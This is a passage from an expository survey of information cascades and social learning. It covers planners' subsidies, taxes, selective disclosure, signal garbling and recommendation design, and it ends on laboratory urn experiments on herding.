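A subsidy of 0.5 is equivalent to evidence of 3 to 1, 0.9 to evidence of 19 to 1, and 0.99 to evidence of 199 to 1. If the public odds favour the crowd by *L* to 1 and the subsidy is equivalent to evidence of *k* to 1, an agent dissents when her signal favours the other side by more than *L*/*k* to 1. At a subsidy of 1, everyone would dissent whatever their signals, so Brandl and colleagues consider only subsidies below 1.

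They measure the cost in two ways. The budget is the expected sum of all subsidies offered, whether or not anyone claims them. The expenditure is the expected sum of those the planner pays.

### Why a finite budget is not enough

Their first theorem concerns signals with regular tails and a tail exponent of at least one, for which selfish agents do not learn efficiently unaided. For these signals, no combination of disclosure policy and subsidies with a finite budget makes learning efficient. Any scheme that makes it efficient must, with probability one, keep offering subsidies that come arbitrarily close to 1.

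The earlier example with uniform private beliefs shows why moderate subsidies fail. Without subsidies, each agent who joins an unbroken run adds 2 to the odds in its favour. With a subsidy equivalent to *k* to 1, she adds 2*k*, because her refusal of the money is further evidence for the crowd. A constant offer of 0.9 is equivalent to 19 to 1, so each agent adds 38 to the odds, and each new agent again needs very strong evidence to dissent. If the planner makes this offer from the second agent onwards, the chance that the first *n* agents are all wrong becomes about 80 times smaller, but it still falls only like 1/*n*, so the expected number of mistakes remains infinite.

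The general proof compares mistakes with movements in the public belief. Let *x* now be the probability that the crowd is wrong, let α be the tail exponent, and suppose that subsidies stay below some level less than 1. When *x* is small, an agent who conforms moves the logarithm of the public odds by roughly *x*^α. An agent who dissents moves it by about ln(1/*x*), but this happens with probability of only about *x*^(α + 1). If α is at least 1, the expected movement is therefore at most a constant multiple of *x*.

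An agent who ignored her signal would be wrong with probability *x*. Using the signal can reduce this only by a constant factor, because an agent whose prior belief favours the wrong choice has at least some fixed chance of drawing a signal that supports it. So if the expected number of mistakes were finite, the total expected movement in the log-odds would be finite too. But efficient learning requires the log-odds to grow without limit, so the expected number of mistakes cannot be finite.

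Hiding part of the history doesn't avoid the problem. An agent who knows less reveals more of her signal but also makes more mistakes, and the same inequality holds for any belief the planner lets her form. So disclosure policies alone cannot make learning efficient when the exponent is at least one. These include showing only the latest few actions and hiding everything from randomly chosen agents.

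Controlling which earlier choices agents see can still reduce mistakes. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, a few signals reveal the state and all the others are right two times in three. If every agent sees all earlier choices and copies when indifferent, the first agent starts a herd that is wrong about one time in three and lasts until someone draws a revealing signal. Hiding the first agent's choice from the second lowers the chance of a wrong herd to 7/27, or about 26 per cent.

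### Large offers that almost nobody claims

The second theorem shows that if everyone sees the whole history, the planner can make learning efficient while spending as little as he likes, although his budget, which includes unclaimed offers, is infinite.

An agent dissents when her private belief in the popular action is below her cutoff, so he sets a floor *c*ₜ for that cutoff at each time *t*. If her cutoff is already at or above the floor, he offers nothing. Otherwise he offers just enough to raise it to *c*ₜ. The floor falls like *t* to the power −1/β, where β lies between α and α + 1.

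Both limits on β matter. Each agent reveals an amount of information proportional to *c*ₜ^α. Because β is above α, the total is infinite and grows fast enough to overturn wrong crowds quickly. The chance that an agent claims the subsidy is at most proportional to *c*ₜ^(α + 1), and because β is below α + 1, these chances have a finite sum. The same bound limits the number of mistakes the subsidies cause. The planner can make the expected payments as small as they want by lowering the whole floor by a constant factor.

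In the uniform example α is 1, so a floor of 0.1 × *t*^(−2/3) works. Expected payments over the infinite queue total less than 0.11, and the chance that anyone ever collects the subsidy is below 11 per cent. By a rough calculation, the millionth agent in a typical queue would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of claiming it, even though the planner would offer her almost exactly the value of a correct choice.

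The planner needs an infinite budget only if he must set aside a separate sum for each agent. A small reserve is enough if he can offer unclaimed money to the next agent. But he must also set each offer extremely precisely. In this example, the offer to the millionth agent must fall short of the full prize by about one part in 10²², because everyone would dissent at the full prize.

A planner who could dictate behaviour would order agents to use such cutoffs, so Brandl and colleagues blame incentives for inefficient learning. For the uniform case they cite cutoffs that Rosenberg and Vieille constructed, and for other regular tails they point to the rules agents would follow if they slightly underrated one another's signals. Their second theorem shows, however, that correcting the incentives takes very little money if the planner's promises are credible and exact.

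The results do not cover normally distributed signals, whose tails are not regular in the required sense. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the impossibility result extends to signals with thinner tails.

### With weak signals, many agents claim the subsidy

Subsidy claims can be rare in this scheme because agents occasionally have overwhelming evidence. With bounded signals, the planner has to pay people to act on evidence that is usually misleading.

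Suppose signals are right 60 per cent of the time and the public belief in state 1 is 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A signal for state 0 lowers the odds to 66 to 1, so the agent thinks action 0 is right with probability 1/67. She will take action 0 only for a subsidy of at least 1 − 2/67, or 0.970. A signal for state 1 raises the odds to 148.5 to 1, and she then needs at least 1 − 2/149.5, or 0.987. The subsidy must therefore lie between about 0.970 and 0.987 for her action to reveal her signal. If it is smaller, she follows the crowd whatever her signal, and if it is larger, she always goes against the crowd.

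At this public belief, a signal for state 0 arrives with probability 0.402, so the expected payment is 0.402 × 0.970, or 0.39. This equals the accuracy the agent gives up by revealing her signal. In general, the expected cost of the smallest sufficient subsidy is the public belief in the popular action minus the accuracy of the signal, so with 60 per cent signals it is at most 0.4 per revealing agent.

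A planner can use such subsidies to run a version of Cheng and colleagues' doubling-block protocol. In each block he picks one agent at random and publicly offers her a subsidy in the right range, or nothing if she would follow her signal anyway. Everyone else acts selfishly. An agent in block *k* then knows at least *k* − 1 revealed signals besides her own, so she is at least as accurate as if she took a majority vote among them. Agent *n* is picked with probability at most 2/*n*, so asymptotic learning holds. Picking a fixed position in each block would not work, as with the prime-numbered agents earlier.

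If the planner subsidises one agent per block, the total expected payment grows slowly, like 0.4 log₂ *n*. This equals the total that the revealing agents lose by obeying the original protocol. Longer blocks would make the total grow even more slowly, but the agents would also learn more slowly.

### Why the total cost has no limit

If signals are bounded, everyone sees the full history and the planner can only add subsidies, then asymptotic learning requires infinite expected spending, however slowly the payments grow. The argument for this does not come from a published source, but it relies on the theorem of Drakopoulos and colleagues that almost sure learning is impossible with bounded signals.

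Suppose asymptotic learning holds and the expected payments have a finite sum. Someone who always copied the latest action would eventually be right almost every time. The public belief is based on the whole history and converges, so it must converge to certainty of the true state.

From some point on, then, the odds in favour of the true state stay so high that no agent would dissent without being paid, whatever her signal, so every later mistake is a subsidised dissent. If signals can move the odds by at most a factor of *B*, then once the public odds pass 3*B* to 1, the crowd is right with probability at least 3/4 whatever the agent's signal, and she will dissent only for a subsidy of at least 1/2.

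If the expected total payment were finite, the total would be finite with probability one. The planner could then make only finitely many payments of 1/2 or more, so only finitely many agents would be wrong. That would be almost sure learning, which is impossible. Drakopoulos and colleagues note that their proof also covers randomised rules. If the planner draws lots in public, as in the block scheme, the argument applies separately to each possible sequence of draws.

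The strength of the signals explains the contrast with the second theorem of Brandl and colleagues. With bounded signals, if dissents from a right crowd are rare enough for the planner to afford to subsidise them forever, there may be too few dissents from a wrong crowd to overturn it. With unbounded signals, dissents can be arbitrarily more likely when the crowd is wrong than when it is right.

The conclusion also depends on what the planner is allowed to do. If he could hide the history from some agents, they would reveal their signals without payment. If he could charge fees, he could balance his budget, as in Smith and Sørensen's scheme, and the agent would bear the whole loss of accuracy herself.

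### Breaking a wrong herd with a limited subsidy

A planner who already knows the right action has an easier task. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2024) uses the cascade model to study what the philosopher Jennifer Morton calls a pessimism trap. People in a disadvantaged community see few others like them succeed at something ambitious, so they reasonably choose more modest aims, and their choices discourage those who come later.

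In the model, the ambitious action is right but the community has settled on the other one. A large subsidy would make everyone take the ambitious action, but later agents would attribute those choices to the money and return to the wrong action when it ended. A small subsidy would change nothing. Blum and colleagues therefore look for a subsidy that persuades only those whose signals favour the ambitious action. They continue it until the revealed signals for that action outnumber those against it by two, after which the correct herd continues without the subsidy.

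Their closed formula for the subsidy contains an algebraic slip. When signals are correct 60 per cent of the time and the public odds are 99 to 1 against the ambitious action, the formula gives a subsidy of 1.46 times the reward for a correct choice, which would make everyone take that action. Their starting inequalities are correct and give the range found above, 0.970 to 0.987 times the reward.

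If signals are right with probability *p*, the correct choice gains 2*p* − 1 on the wrong one per agent on average. It starts two behind and has to finish two ahead, which takes an expected 4/(2*p* − 1) agents. Each subsidy is smaller than the reward for a correct choice, so the expected total is at most 4/(2*p* − 1) rewards. If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, this bound is 20 rewards, but the planner needs to subsidise only about 12 agents on average, and the smallest effective subsidies total about 3.4 rewards.

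This finite cost doesn't contradict the previous argument, because here the planner supplies the missing knowledge. The agents must also infer nothing from which action he subsidises. Blum and colleagues assume that the agents don't trust him; if they did, he could just tell them the answer.

A second scheme requires the planner to know less. There are several communities, the right action may differ between them, and the planner knows neither which action is right for each nor which community the next agent belongs to. He draws each subsidy at random from a list that includes an effective amount for every relevant state of opinion. If the amount is effective for the agent who receives it, her action reveals her signal. If it is not, her community learns nothing from her action, though the money may still lead her to make the wrong choice.

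For any target probability below one, enough draws will bring all the communities to the right herd with at least that probability. When the communities are equally common, the number of draws that Blum and colleagues calculate grows at least as fast as the square of the number of communities. Some chance of error remains because the planner stops at a finite lead. If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, a single community needs a lead of 12 to bring the chance of settling on the wrong action below 1 per cent.

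The evidence for the first scheme comes from simulations of the model with 10 to 1,000 agents, whose signals were right between 51 and 99 per cent of the time. The subsidy helped most when signals were weak. But with 51 per cent signals, the subsidy was still running when the simulations ended. This is expected for a queue of 100 agents, because the formula predicts that the subsidy will run for 200 rounds.

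The model also omits much of what makes ambition difficult. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, points out that the reward in the model comes immediately, whereas a real ambitious choice often requires a long and risky investment. A subsidy that leaves someone nearly indifferent in the model might do little for a student who can't risk failing.

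Limited funds can also be used to improve the evidence. In *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025), a planner divides a fixed budget between the accuracy of signals in the two states to maximise the chance of a correct cascade. In the urn model, raising accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent would cut the chance of a wrong herd from 31 to 16 per cent.

### Taxing the option that looks better

A tax on the popular action has the same effect on choices as an equal subsidy for the other action, but it raises money. Martynov (2020), in *Essays on Social Learning and Networks*, studies a planner who sets a tax or subsidy in each period to maximise the discounted sum of agents' payoffs. The planner passes whatever is collected from one agent to the next with interest, so the scheme balances its budget. An agent can't affect the amount she receives, so this transfer doesn't influence her choice.

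The best policy is to tax the product that is more likely to be better. When an agent buys it despite the tax, the purchase is stronger evidence that the product is better, and refusals become more common. Because the tax depends only on the public belief, agents can infer that belief from the price without knowing the order of earlier choices.

When signals can take only two values, the planner taxes the leading product just enough that agents' choices still reveal their signals, and stops the tax once the product's lead reaches a chosen size. In Martynov's example, where signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.9, the planner should stop at a lead of four. This lowers the chance of a wrong herd from 30 to 3 per cent.

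Two details make the benefit look larger than it is. First, the equations behind the example are conditional on the state, so the value of a correct herd should be one, but it is set to the public belief, which is lower. With this corrected, the optimal lead is three and the chance of a wrong herd is 7 per cent. Second, the 30 per cent figure assumes that indifferent agents copy. If they follow their own signals, as in the urn example, an untaxed herd is wrong 16 per cent of the time, and the best tax raises the average payoff only from 0.803 to 0.825.

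Like the planner in the section on altruism, who has the same objective, Martynov's planner eventually lets herds form whenever signals are bounded.

For unbounded signals with uniform private beliefs, Martynov calculated the best taxes numerically, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Public belief in the popular product | Best tax | Equivalent evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 1.3 to 1 |
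| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 3.3 to 1 |

At a public belief of 0.999, each further purchase raises the odds by about 6.6 instead of 2, so the public belief approaches the truth more than three times as fast. The welfare gain is smaller, about 10 per cent of the shortfall that remains without taxes. Martynov proves that the best tax stays bounded below 1 however certain the public becomes. The first theorem of Brandl and colleagues then implies that the expected number of mistakes remains infinite, so a planner who discounts the future would not choose efficient learning here, although he could achieve it.

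## Deciding what each person is shown

With bounded signals, subsidies alone bring selfish agents to the truth only if the planner never stops paying. A planner who controls what each agent sees of the past can get the same result without paying anyone.

### Hiding the history at random

Suppose a teacher runs the urn experiment and keeps the list of guesses. He shows student *n* nothing with probability 1/*n* and the whole list otherwise. Everyone knows this rule, but only student *n* knows whether she saw the list. The class then behaves exactly like the network in which student *n* sees nobody with probability 1/*n*, so asymptotic learning occurs.

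As in that network, each student's best guess is the one the teacher wants, so this is an equilibrium. A student who sees nothing still follows her draw, because the teacher's lottery is independent of the urn.

The lottery must not depend on which colour is ahead. If the teacher hid the list only during blue cascades, a student who saw nothing would infer that the odds on blue were at least 4 to 1. She would say blue whatever she drew, so her guess would reveal nothing about her draw.

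The teacher doesn't need to know how accurate the draws are, whereas a planner who pays subsidies must set each one within a narrow range. But the method works only if students who aren't shown the list base their guesses on their own draws. If the initial odds were 3 to 1 in favour of yellow, every student who wasn't shown the list would say yellow, whatever she drew. The list would then contain no evidence, so it wouldn't matter who saw it.

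The teacher can also mark the guesses that came from students who saw nothing. Later students then know that each of those guesses matches the student's own draw, even if it agrees with the crowd. By a rough calculation, this halves the lowest achievable error rate, from about 11.6/*n* to 5.8/*n*, with a hiding probability of about 17.5/*n*.

Only students who see nothing can do worse than in an ordinary class, where everyone sees the list. Their chance of guessing correctly falls by at most 2/15. If the teacher hides the list from the *n*th student with probability 1/*n*, the first million students together lose fewer than two correct guesses on average. Students who see the list do at least as well as in an ordinary class, because their list contains at least as much evidence.

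### Letting a group choose first

A planner can also have some agents choose before there is any history to see. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000) evaluated this strategy for a social planner and for a firm launching a product. Economists often call these early agents guinea pigs, and Bikhchandani and colleagues call such agents "sacrificial lambs".

The table shows the effect in a class of 100 students who draw from the urn. The first group guesses without seeing anyone else's guess, and the rest guess one at a time, each seeing the full list of earlier guesses.

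| Size of the first group | Chance that the later herd is wrong | Expected wrong guesses among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 20.5 |
| 9 | 10.4% | 12.6 |
| 19 | 4.8% | 10.3 |
| 39 | 1.2% | 13.7 |

The best group size is 19. A larger group makes the herd more reliable but leaves too few students to benefit. Each tenfold increase in the size of the class raises the best group size by roughly 35. In an endless queue, no single group is large enough for asymptotic learning, because a finite number of draws always leaves some chance of a wrong herd.

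Sgroi suggests that firms' promotions can be understood in the same way, as attempts to overcome the herd externality and increase sales. A firm with a good product gains if enough early customers judge it for themselves.

### Asking the person in front

In *Social Learning with Questions*, each agent sees the full history and may also ask the agent immediately before them one yes-or-no question. The planner supplies a guidebook that specifies each agent's question.

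Suppose the first two students have said blue. The third says blue whatever she draws. If the fourth draws yellow, he asks her whether she drew yellow too. If she did, the four draws are evenly split, so he follows his own and says yellow. Everyone who knows the guidebook can then infer that both drew yellow, which ends the cascade. If he says blue instead, the public odds on blue rise from 4:1 to 6.4:1.

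Ending the cascade now takes more evidence than two yellow draws. Following the guidebook, each student in a longer stretch learns from the person ahead whether any two students in a row have drawn the cascade's colour, and passes the answer on. A long stretch without such a pair is strong evidence that the cascade is wrong, and the student at the end can act on it. If the cascade continues, the next stretch may have to be longer.

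The stretches lengthen slowly enough that some student eventually ends every wrong cascade, but fast enough that a right one has a positive chance of lasting forever. Learning is therefore almost sure, even though signals are bounded. The impossibility theorem of Drakopoulos and colleagues doesn't apply because it assumes that only actions pass between agents. When answers also pass along the queue, one student can act on many draws, and dissent can be arbitrarily more likely in a wrong cascade than in a right one.

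No student has to guess against her own interest, but most of those who relay answers gain nothing from asking. The paper assumes that asking takes no effort and that people are willing to help their successors. If asking took even a little effort, a selfish student wouldn't ask when the answer couldn't change her guess, and answers would stop being passed along. Lying is less of a concern, because a student who has already guessed has nothing to gain from it.

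### Blurring private signals

A planner who cannot hide the history may still be able to restrict each agent's own evidence. In *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers study a regulator who can make private signals less informative but not more informative. Less informative signals hurt the agents who receive them but can make the eventual herd more reliable.

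Suppose a medical test is positive 53 per cent of the time if a treatment works and 6 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 9, and a negative one halves them. If each doctor in a queue runs the test and sees what earlier doctors chose, they herd on the wrong choice about 11 per cent of the time. Many of these wrong herds form too easily. For example, if the first doctor gets a positive result, the odds are 9 to 1 and every later doctor copies him.

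The regulator can make the last informative action count for more. He first gives doctors blurred results, so that the public odds move in small steps. Just before the odds reach 2 to 1, where a cascade would begin, he gives the next doctor a full result. If it is positive, the odds jump to almost 18 to 1 and a cascade begins. If it is negative, they return to about even and the process starts again. If the odds fall instead, he stops blurring just before they reach 1 to 9, and a negative result takes them to almost 1 to 18. The herd is then wrong only about 5 per cent of the time.

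In general, the possible signals can be split into a high group and a low group, and the likelihood ratio of the high group divided by that of the low group. The largest quotient from any such split gives the best possible odds of a correct herd. Here it is 9 ÷ (1/2), or 18. The regulator can get as close to this limit as he likes, even if he fixes the schedule of blurred and full signals in advance, without watching anyone's choices.

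When signals are bounded, the limit is finite, so blurring never achieves asymptotic learning. For the urn, the limit is 2 ÷ 1/2, or 4, which gives the same 20 per cent chance of a wrong herd as before, so blurring doesn't help. It also doesn't help if private beliefs are spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4. Blurring helps most when signals are unbounded in one direction only. Arieli and colleagues construct such signals for which an ordinary herd is right barely more than half the time, while a regulator can make the herd right almost always.

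Blurring private signals achieves less than hiding the history because everyone still sees all past actions. Once a cascade begins, people ignore their private signals, whether or not those signals are blurred.

### When the planner wants people to accept

Some planners care more about how many people choose an option than about whether they choose correctly. In *Managing Learning Structures*, Sato and Shirakawa (2025) consider a health authority that wants as many people as possible to take a new vaccine. People take it only if they think it is more likely than not to be worthwhile.

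Whether the authority should show earlier decisions depends on people's own evidence. Suppose that evidence leaves three in four people 60 per cent confident in the vaccine and the rest 20 per cent confident. If nobody sees earlier decisions, 75 per cent accept. If everyone sees them and the first person refuses, everyone after her refuses too, so the authority should hide them. Now suppose one in four people are 80 per cent confident and the rest are 40 per cent confident. Only 25 per cent accept when decisions are hidden. When decisions are visible, one acceptance at the start is enough to make everyone accept, and about 58 per cent eventually do.

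Finding the best network of who sees whom is difficult, so Sato and Shirakawa solve a broader problem. In it, the authority asks people how confident they are and uses everyone's answers to decide who gets the vaccine, without payments. The solution gives an upper limit on what any network can achieve. Hiding all earlier decisions reaches that limit for some distributions of confidence in which many people are slightly more confident than not.

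The best mechanism turns away the most pessimistic people, even when everyone's evidence together favours the vaccine. Pessimists would accept only an offer that took effect when other people's evidence was very encouraging. If the mechanism made that offer, more confident people would pretend to be pessimists to get the same protection, and fewer people would be vaccinated overall. In an example with two people whose private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, anyone whose belief is below 3/8 is turned away.

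### Recommending something nobody has tried

In the models so far, people start with evidence that their actions may fail to reveal. But often the evidence doesn't exist until somebody tries an option. In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) study a planner who sees how each earlier choice turned out and makes recommendations to selfish agents, who see only the recommendations they receive. The agents choose between two options, and trying an option once reveals how good it is.

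Suppose travellers choose between a familiar hotel and a new one. The familiar hotel's quality is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 10, and the new one's anything from 0 to 10, so the averages are 7 and 5. The first traveller picks the familiar hotel, and a booking platform learns its quality, *r*.

If the platform published *r*, the second traveller would try the new hotel only if *r* was below 5, which has probability 1/6. Otherwise nobody would ever try it. At *r* = 6, for example, everyone would stay at the familiar hotel, even though the new one would have a 40 per cent chance of being better.

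The platform does better by keeping *r* secret and recommending the new hotel to the second traveller whenever *r* is below 6. She knows this rule, so she can infer from the recommendation that the familiar hotel's quality is between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. The new hotel's average is also 5, so she is willing to try it. The chance that she does so doubles to 1/3.

The third traveller may hear the same recommendation for either of two reasons. With probability 0.17, the second traveller has tried the new hotel and found it better, and following the recommendation gains the third traveller 2.53 on average. With probability 0.24, *r* is between 6 and 7.46 and nobody has tried the new hotel, so following it loses him 1.73 on average. He can't tell which case he is in, and the expected gain and loss cancel, so he is willing to follow. The platform chose 7.46 because any higher limit would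 make him refuse.

| Traveller | Tries the untested hotel if *r* is between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 6 and 7.46 |
| 4 | 7.46 and 8.57 |
| 5 | 8.57 and 9.45 |
| 6 | 9.45 and 10 |

By the sixth traveller at the latest, the platform knows both qualities, and every later traveller gets the better hotel. If the queue were short, the platform would skip the last few experiments, because a new hotel can hardly beat a familiar one whose quality is close to 10. Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy always uses rising thresholds like these. However long the queue is, the number of people who choose the worse option stays below a fixed limit.

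The policy works only if the familiar option can turn out worse than the untested one is on average. If the familiar hotel's quality were never below 5, every traveller would know that no result there could justify switching, so no recommendation could persuade anyone to experiment.

Kremer and colleagues also find that a planner with some money should spend it all on persuading the second agent. If agents know only roughly where they are in the queue, the planner can do better still, because each then gives more weight to the chance that others have already experimented.

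They mention a case in which full disclosure had the opposite effect. An Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly went abroad for the operation, and transplants in Israel virtually stopped.

### How often a platform can recommend untested products

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, ask how many users a platform can send to an untested product before users stop believing its recommendations. They call recommending an untested product "spam".

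In their simplest example, a film is good with probability *p*, and watching it costs *c*, which is more than *p*. A good film is worth 1 and a bad one 0, so nobody would watch without further information. If the film is good, the platform's own research discovers this with probability ρ. The platform then recommends it to everyone. If the research finds nothing, the platform can still recommend it to a share of users of at most

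(1 − *c*)ρ*p* / (*c*(1 − ρ*p*) − *p*(1 − ρ)).

Let *p* = 0.4, *c* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1. The limit on spam is then one user in six. A user receives a genuine recommendation with probability 0.04 and spam with probability 0.96 × 1/6 = 0.16. A genuinely recommended film is certainly good, and a spammed one is good with probability 3/8, so a recommended film is good half the time, just enough to cover the cost. Any more spam would make users ignore all recommendations, including the genuine ones.

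If ρ doubles to 0.2, the platform can send spam to two in seven users. If ρ is zero, it can't send any, because a recommendation would then contain no information. So a platform's own research provides evidence directly and also makes its experiments credible.

In the full model, users arrive continuously and the amount of spam first rises and then falls to zero. Just after a release, hardly anyone has watched the film, so users doubt that a recommendation is genuine and the platform must send little spam. As time passes, it becomes more plausible that someone has found the film to be good, and the platform can send more. But if no good news arrives, the platform becomes pessimistic about the film and eventually stops sending spam.

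An earlier version, *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), lets users wait for others to experiment first. In that case, the platform does best to give no information for a while after the release, then send a burst of spam and gradually reduce it. If users differ in how much they give up by experimenting and the platform can't observe this, full transparency may be best.

Trying an option usually gives only a noisy indication of its quality. Computer scientists call this problem incentivised exploration and measure a policy by its regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If everyone sees all past results, regret typically grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*, because a few unlucky results can make everyone abandon the best option. The best disclosure policies reduce this growth to roughly √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred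 times as many users lose only about ten times as much in total. In the worst case, even a planner whom everyone obeyed could not make regret grow more slowly.

Some of these policies show people earlier users' ratings, so users don't have to trust a bare recommendation. The platform decides in advance whose ratings each user will see. Early users are in small groups that see only a few ratings, so different groups try different options. Later users see the ratings from many groups. The platform can't pick out ratings that favour one option, because it chooses whose ratings to show before any ratings exist.

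Disclosure can achieve less in the queue with private signals, where, as Brandl and colleagues proved, it often cannot make learning efficient.

### Fairness, honesty and leaks

Hiding the history at random burdens a few people. Those near the front are the most likely to be chosen, but they also have the least to lose. In the urn example, seeing the list doesn't help the second student and raises the third student's chance of being right by only 7 percentage points. Che and Hörner argue that on a platform with many products, someone who experiments with one product gains more from what others have discovered about the rest than they lose by experimenting. That argument doesn't apply to a patient who makes one important choice in a lifetime.

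*Social Learning with Questions* calls reduced or distorted views of history "philosophically troubling", because they require agents to trust that the designer means well. But agents in the models know the policy and draw correct conclusions from what they see. The teacher who hides the list says nothing false, and each student would make the same guess if he explained the whole scheme to her again. Spam is harder to defend, because it works only if users can't tell it from a genuine recommendation. Some real users believe whatever a platform tells them. Che and Hörner note that aggressive spam may be optimal for a platform with many such users, who are deceived by it.

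A planner with other aims could misuse the same tools. Suppose the urn has only a 40 per cent chance of being blue, and a regulator wants everyone to say blue. Arieli and colleagues' results imply that by blurring draws in response to past guesses, he can produce a blue herd almost 2/3 of the time, even though every student reasons correctly. In *Herd Design* (2023), Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky find that people's learning from one another can limit what a self-interested designer achieves, but does not always do so. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), Arghal, He and colleagues study planners, such as language models, that control the information people receive while those people also learn from earlier decisions.

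Agents may also learn the history from other sources. For a student late in the urn queue, seeing the list raises the chance of being right by almost 1/3, so she has a strong reason to ask a classmate. Suppose nine in ten of the students from whom the teacher hides the list find out what it says. The rest still reveal their draws, and student *n* is one of them with probability 1/(10*n*). The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so asymptotic learning still occurs, though it is slower unless the teacher hides the list more often. It fails only if practically everyone looks, as late agents do in Song's model when looking is easy enough.

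Recommendations are more vulnerable to leaks. A traveller who discovers that the familiar hotel's quality is 5.5 will refuse to try the new one, whatever the platform recommends. Kremer and colleagues note that TripAdvisor's users can read individual reviews but mostly rely on its rankings, because there are too many reviews to read. Users may also try to find out their position in the queue, since a recommendation is more likely to be an experiment at some positions than at others. The platform can remove this incentive by using the thresholds that work when every user knows her position, but it then learns more slowly.

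## What people do in the laboratory

The results so far assume that people copy a crowd if and only if it is in their interest. Economists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly with the urn from the first section. Subjects tend to start copying later than selfish agents would in theory, so their guesses reveal more of their private information. But many also put too much trust in long runs of matching guesses, which makes wrong herds harder to overturn.

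### Six people and an urn

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first of these experiments in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Six subjects at a time played the urn game described earlier. Each guessed which of two urns was in use after seeing a private draw that indicated the right urn two times in three. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later re-examined 45 of these sequences in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. In 64 per cent of them, one urn came to lead by two guesses and everyone afterwards chose it. In another 27 per cent, one urn came to lead by two guesses but somebody later chose the other.

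Experimenters call such a run a cascade once the lead reaches two. By the definition in earlier sections it often isn't one, because the guesses still depend on the draws. Subjects went against the run more than 25 per cent of the time when their draw contradicted it, compared with nearly 5 per cent when their draw agreed with it.

With rates of 25 and 5 per cent, a subject dissents from a wrong run with probability 0.183 and from a right one with probability 0.117. A dissent therefore multiplies the odds that the run is wrong by 1.57. Each further agreement raises the odds that it is right by about 8 per cent, so learning continues during these runs, but more slowly.

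### How reluctant people are to follow others

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled the data from 13 such experiments and used them to estimate, for each combination of history and private signal, how often a subject would have been right to contradict her signal. A payoff-maximiser would contradict her signal whenever the odds that it was wrong exceeded 1 to 1, but the average subject did so only when they exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, subjects did so 44 per cent of the time. They earned 53 per cent of what they could have earned in those situations, which Weizsäcker notes is hardly better than choosing at random.

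Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, showed that this method exaggerates the subjects' mistakes. It estimates the accuracy of the signals from the sample, although the experimenters had told the subjects the true accuracy. In a small sample, chance can make a good decision look bad. In four treatments, the estimates implied that the first person in the queue should contradict her own signal, although she had nobody to follow.

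To measure the distortion, they calculated how imaginary players would behave if they understood the evidence perfectly but sometimes made mistakes, more often when a mistake would lose them little. These players followed others 88 per cent of the time when that was truly the best choice, but the original method would have put the figure at 61 per cent.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

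| | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Odds against her own signal at which the average subject contradicts it | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Share of right decisions when following others is best | 44% | 60% |
| Share of possible earnings in those situations | 53% | 87% |

When their own signal was the better guide, subjects followed it 92 per cent of the time and received 93 per cent of the possible earnings. So subjects are reluctant to follow others, but this reluctance costs them little. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer also collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment, in which the reluctance nearly disappeared.

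The correction affects when copying begins and how often herds are wrong. A student who draws yellow after two blue guesses faces odds of 2 to 1 against her draw. If everyone's threshold for copying were slightly above that, copying would begin at a lead of three and one herd in nine would be wrong. With a threshold of 1.6 to 1, copying begins at a lead of two, as in the selfish model, and one herd in five is wrong. Real thresholds vary, however, and the guesses of people with high thresholds still add some evidence.

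### Queues of twenty and forty

Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people because sequences of six are too short to show what happens after a run breaks. They paid a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one.

| Chance that a draw is right | People in the sequence | Sequences | Sequences with one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 |
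| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 |

The selfish model predicts one cascade per sequence, which never breaks. In the experiment, most cascades broke, and 84 per cent of the people who broke them had drawn contrary evidence. Wrong cascades were also replaced by right ones more often than the reverse. In sequences of 20 people with the more accurate draws, 30 per cent of the wrong cascades that broke gave way to a right one, and 9 per cent of the right cascades that broke gave way to a wrong one. But the instability depends on the draws being weak evidence. In one extra session with draws that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences contained a cascade that never broke.

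Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but choose the better action more often the larger its advantage, and everyone allows for such mistakes in others. People whose own draw contradicts the crowd expect to lose less by dissenting, so they are more likely to dissent. Dissent is therefore always some evidence against the crowd, and the public belief converges to the truth.

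With the parameters that Goeree and colleagues estimated, a person who was certain of the right answer would still guess wrong about 1.4 per cent of the time. Asymptotic learning therefore fails in this model, even though the public belief becomes certain. Goeree and colleagues didn't ask subjects what they believed, so the beliefs had to be inferred from the guesses and the model.

### Changing what people are paid for

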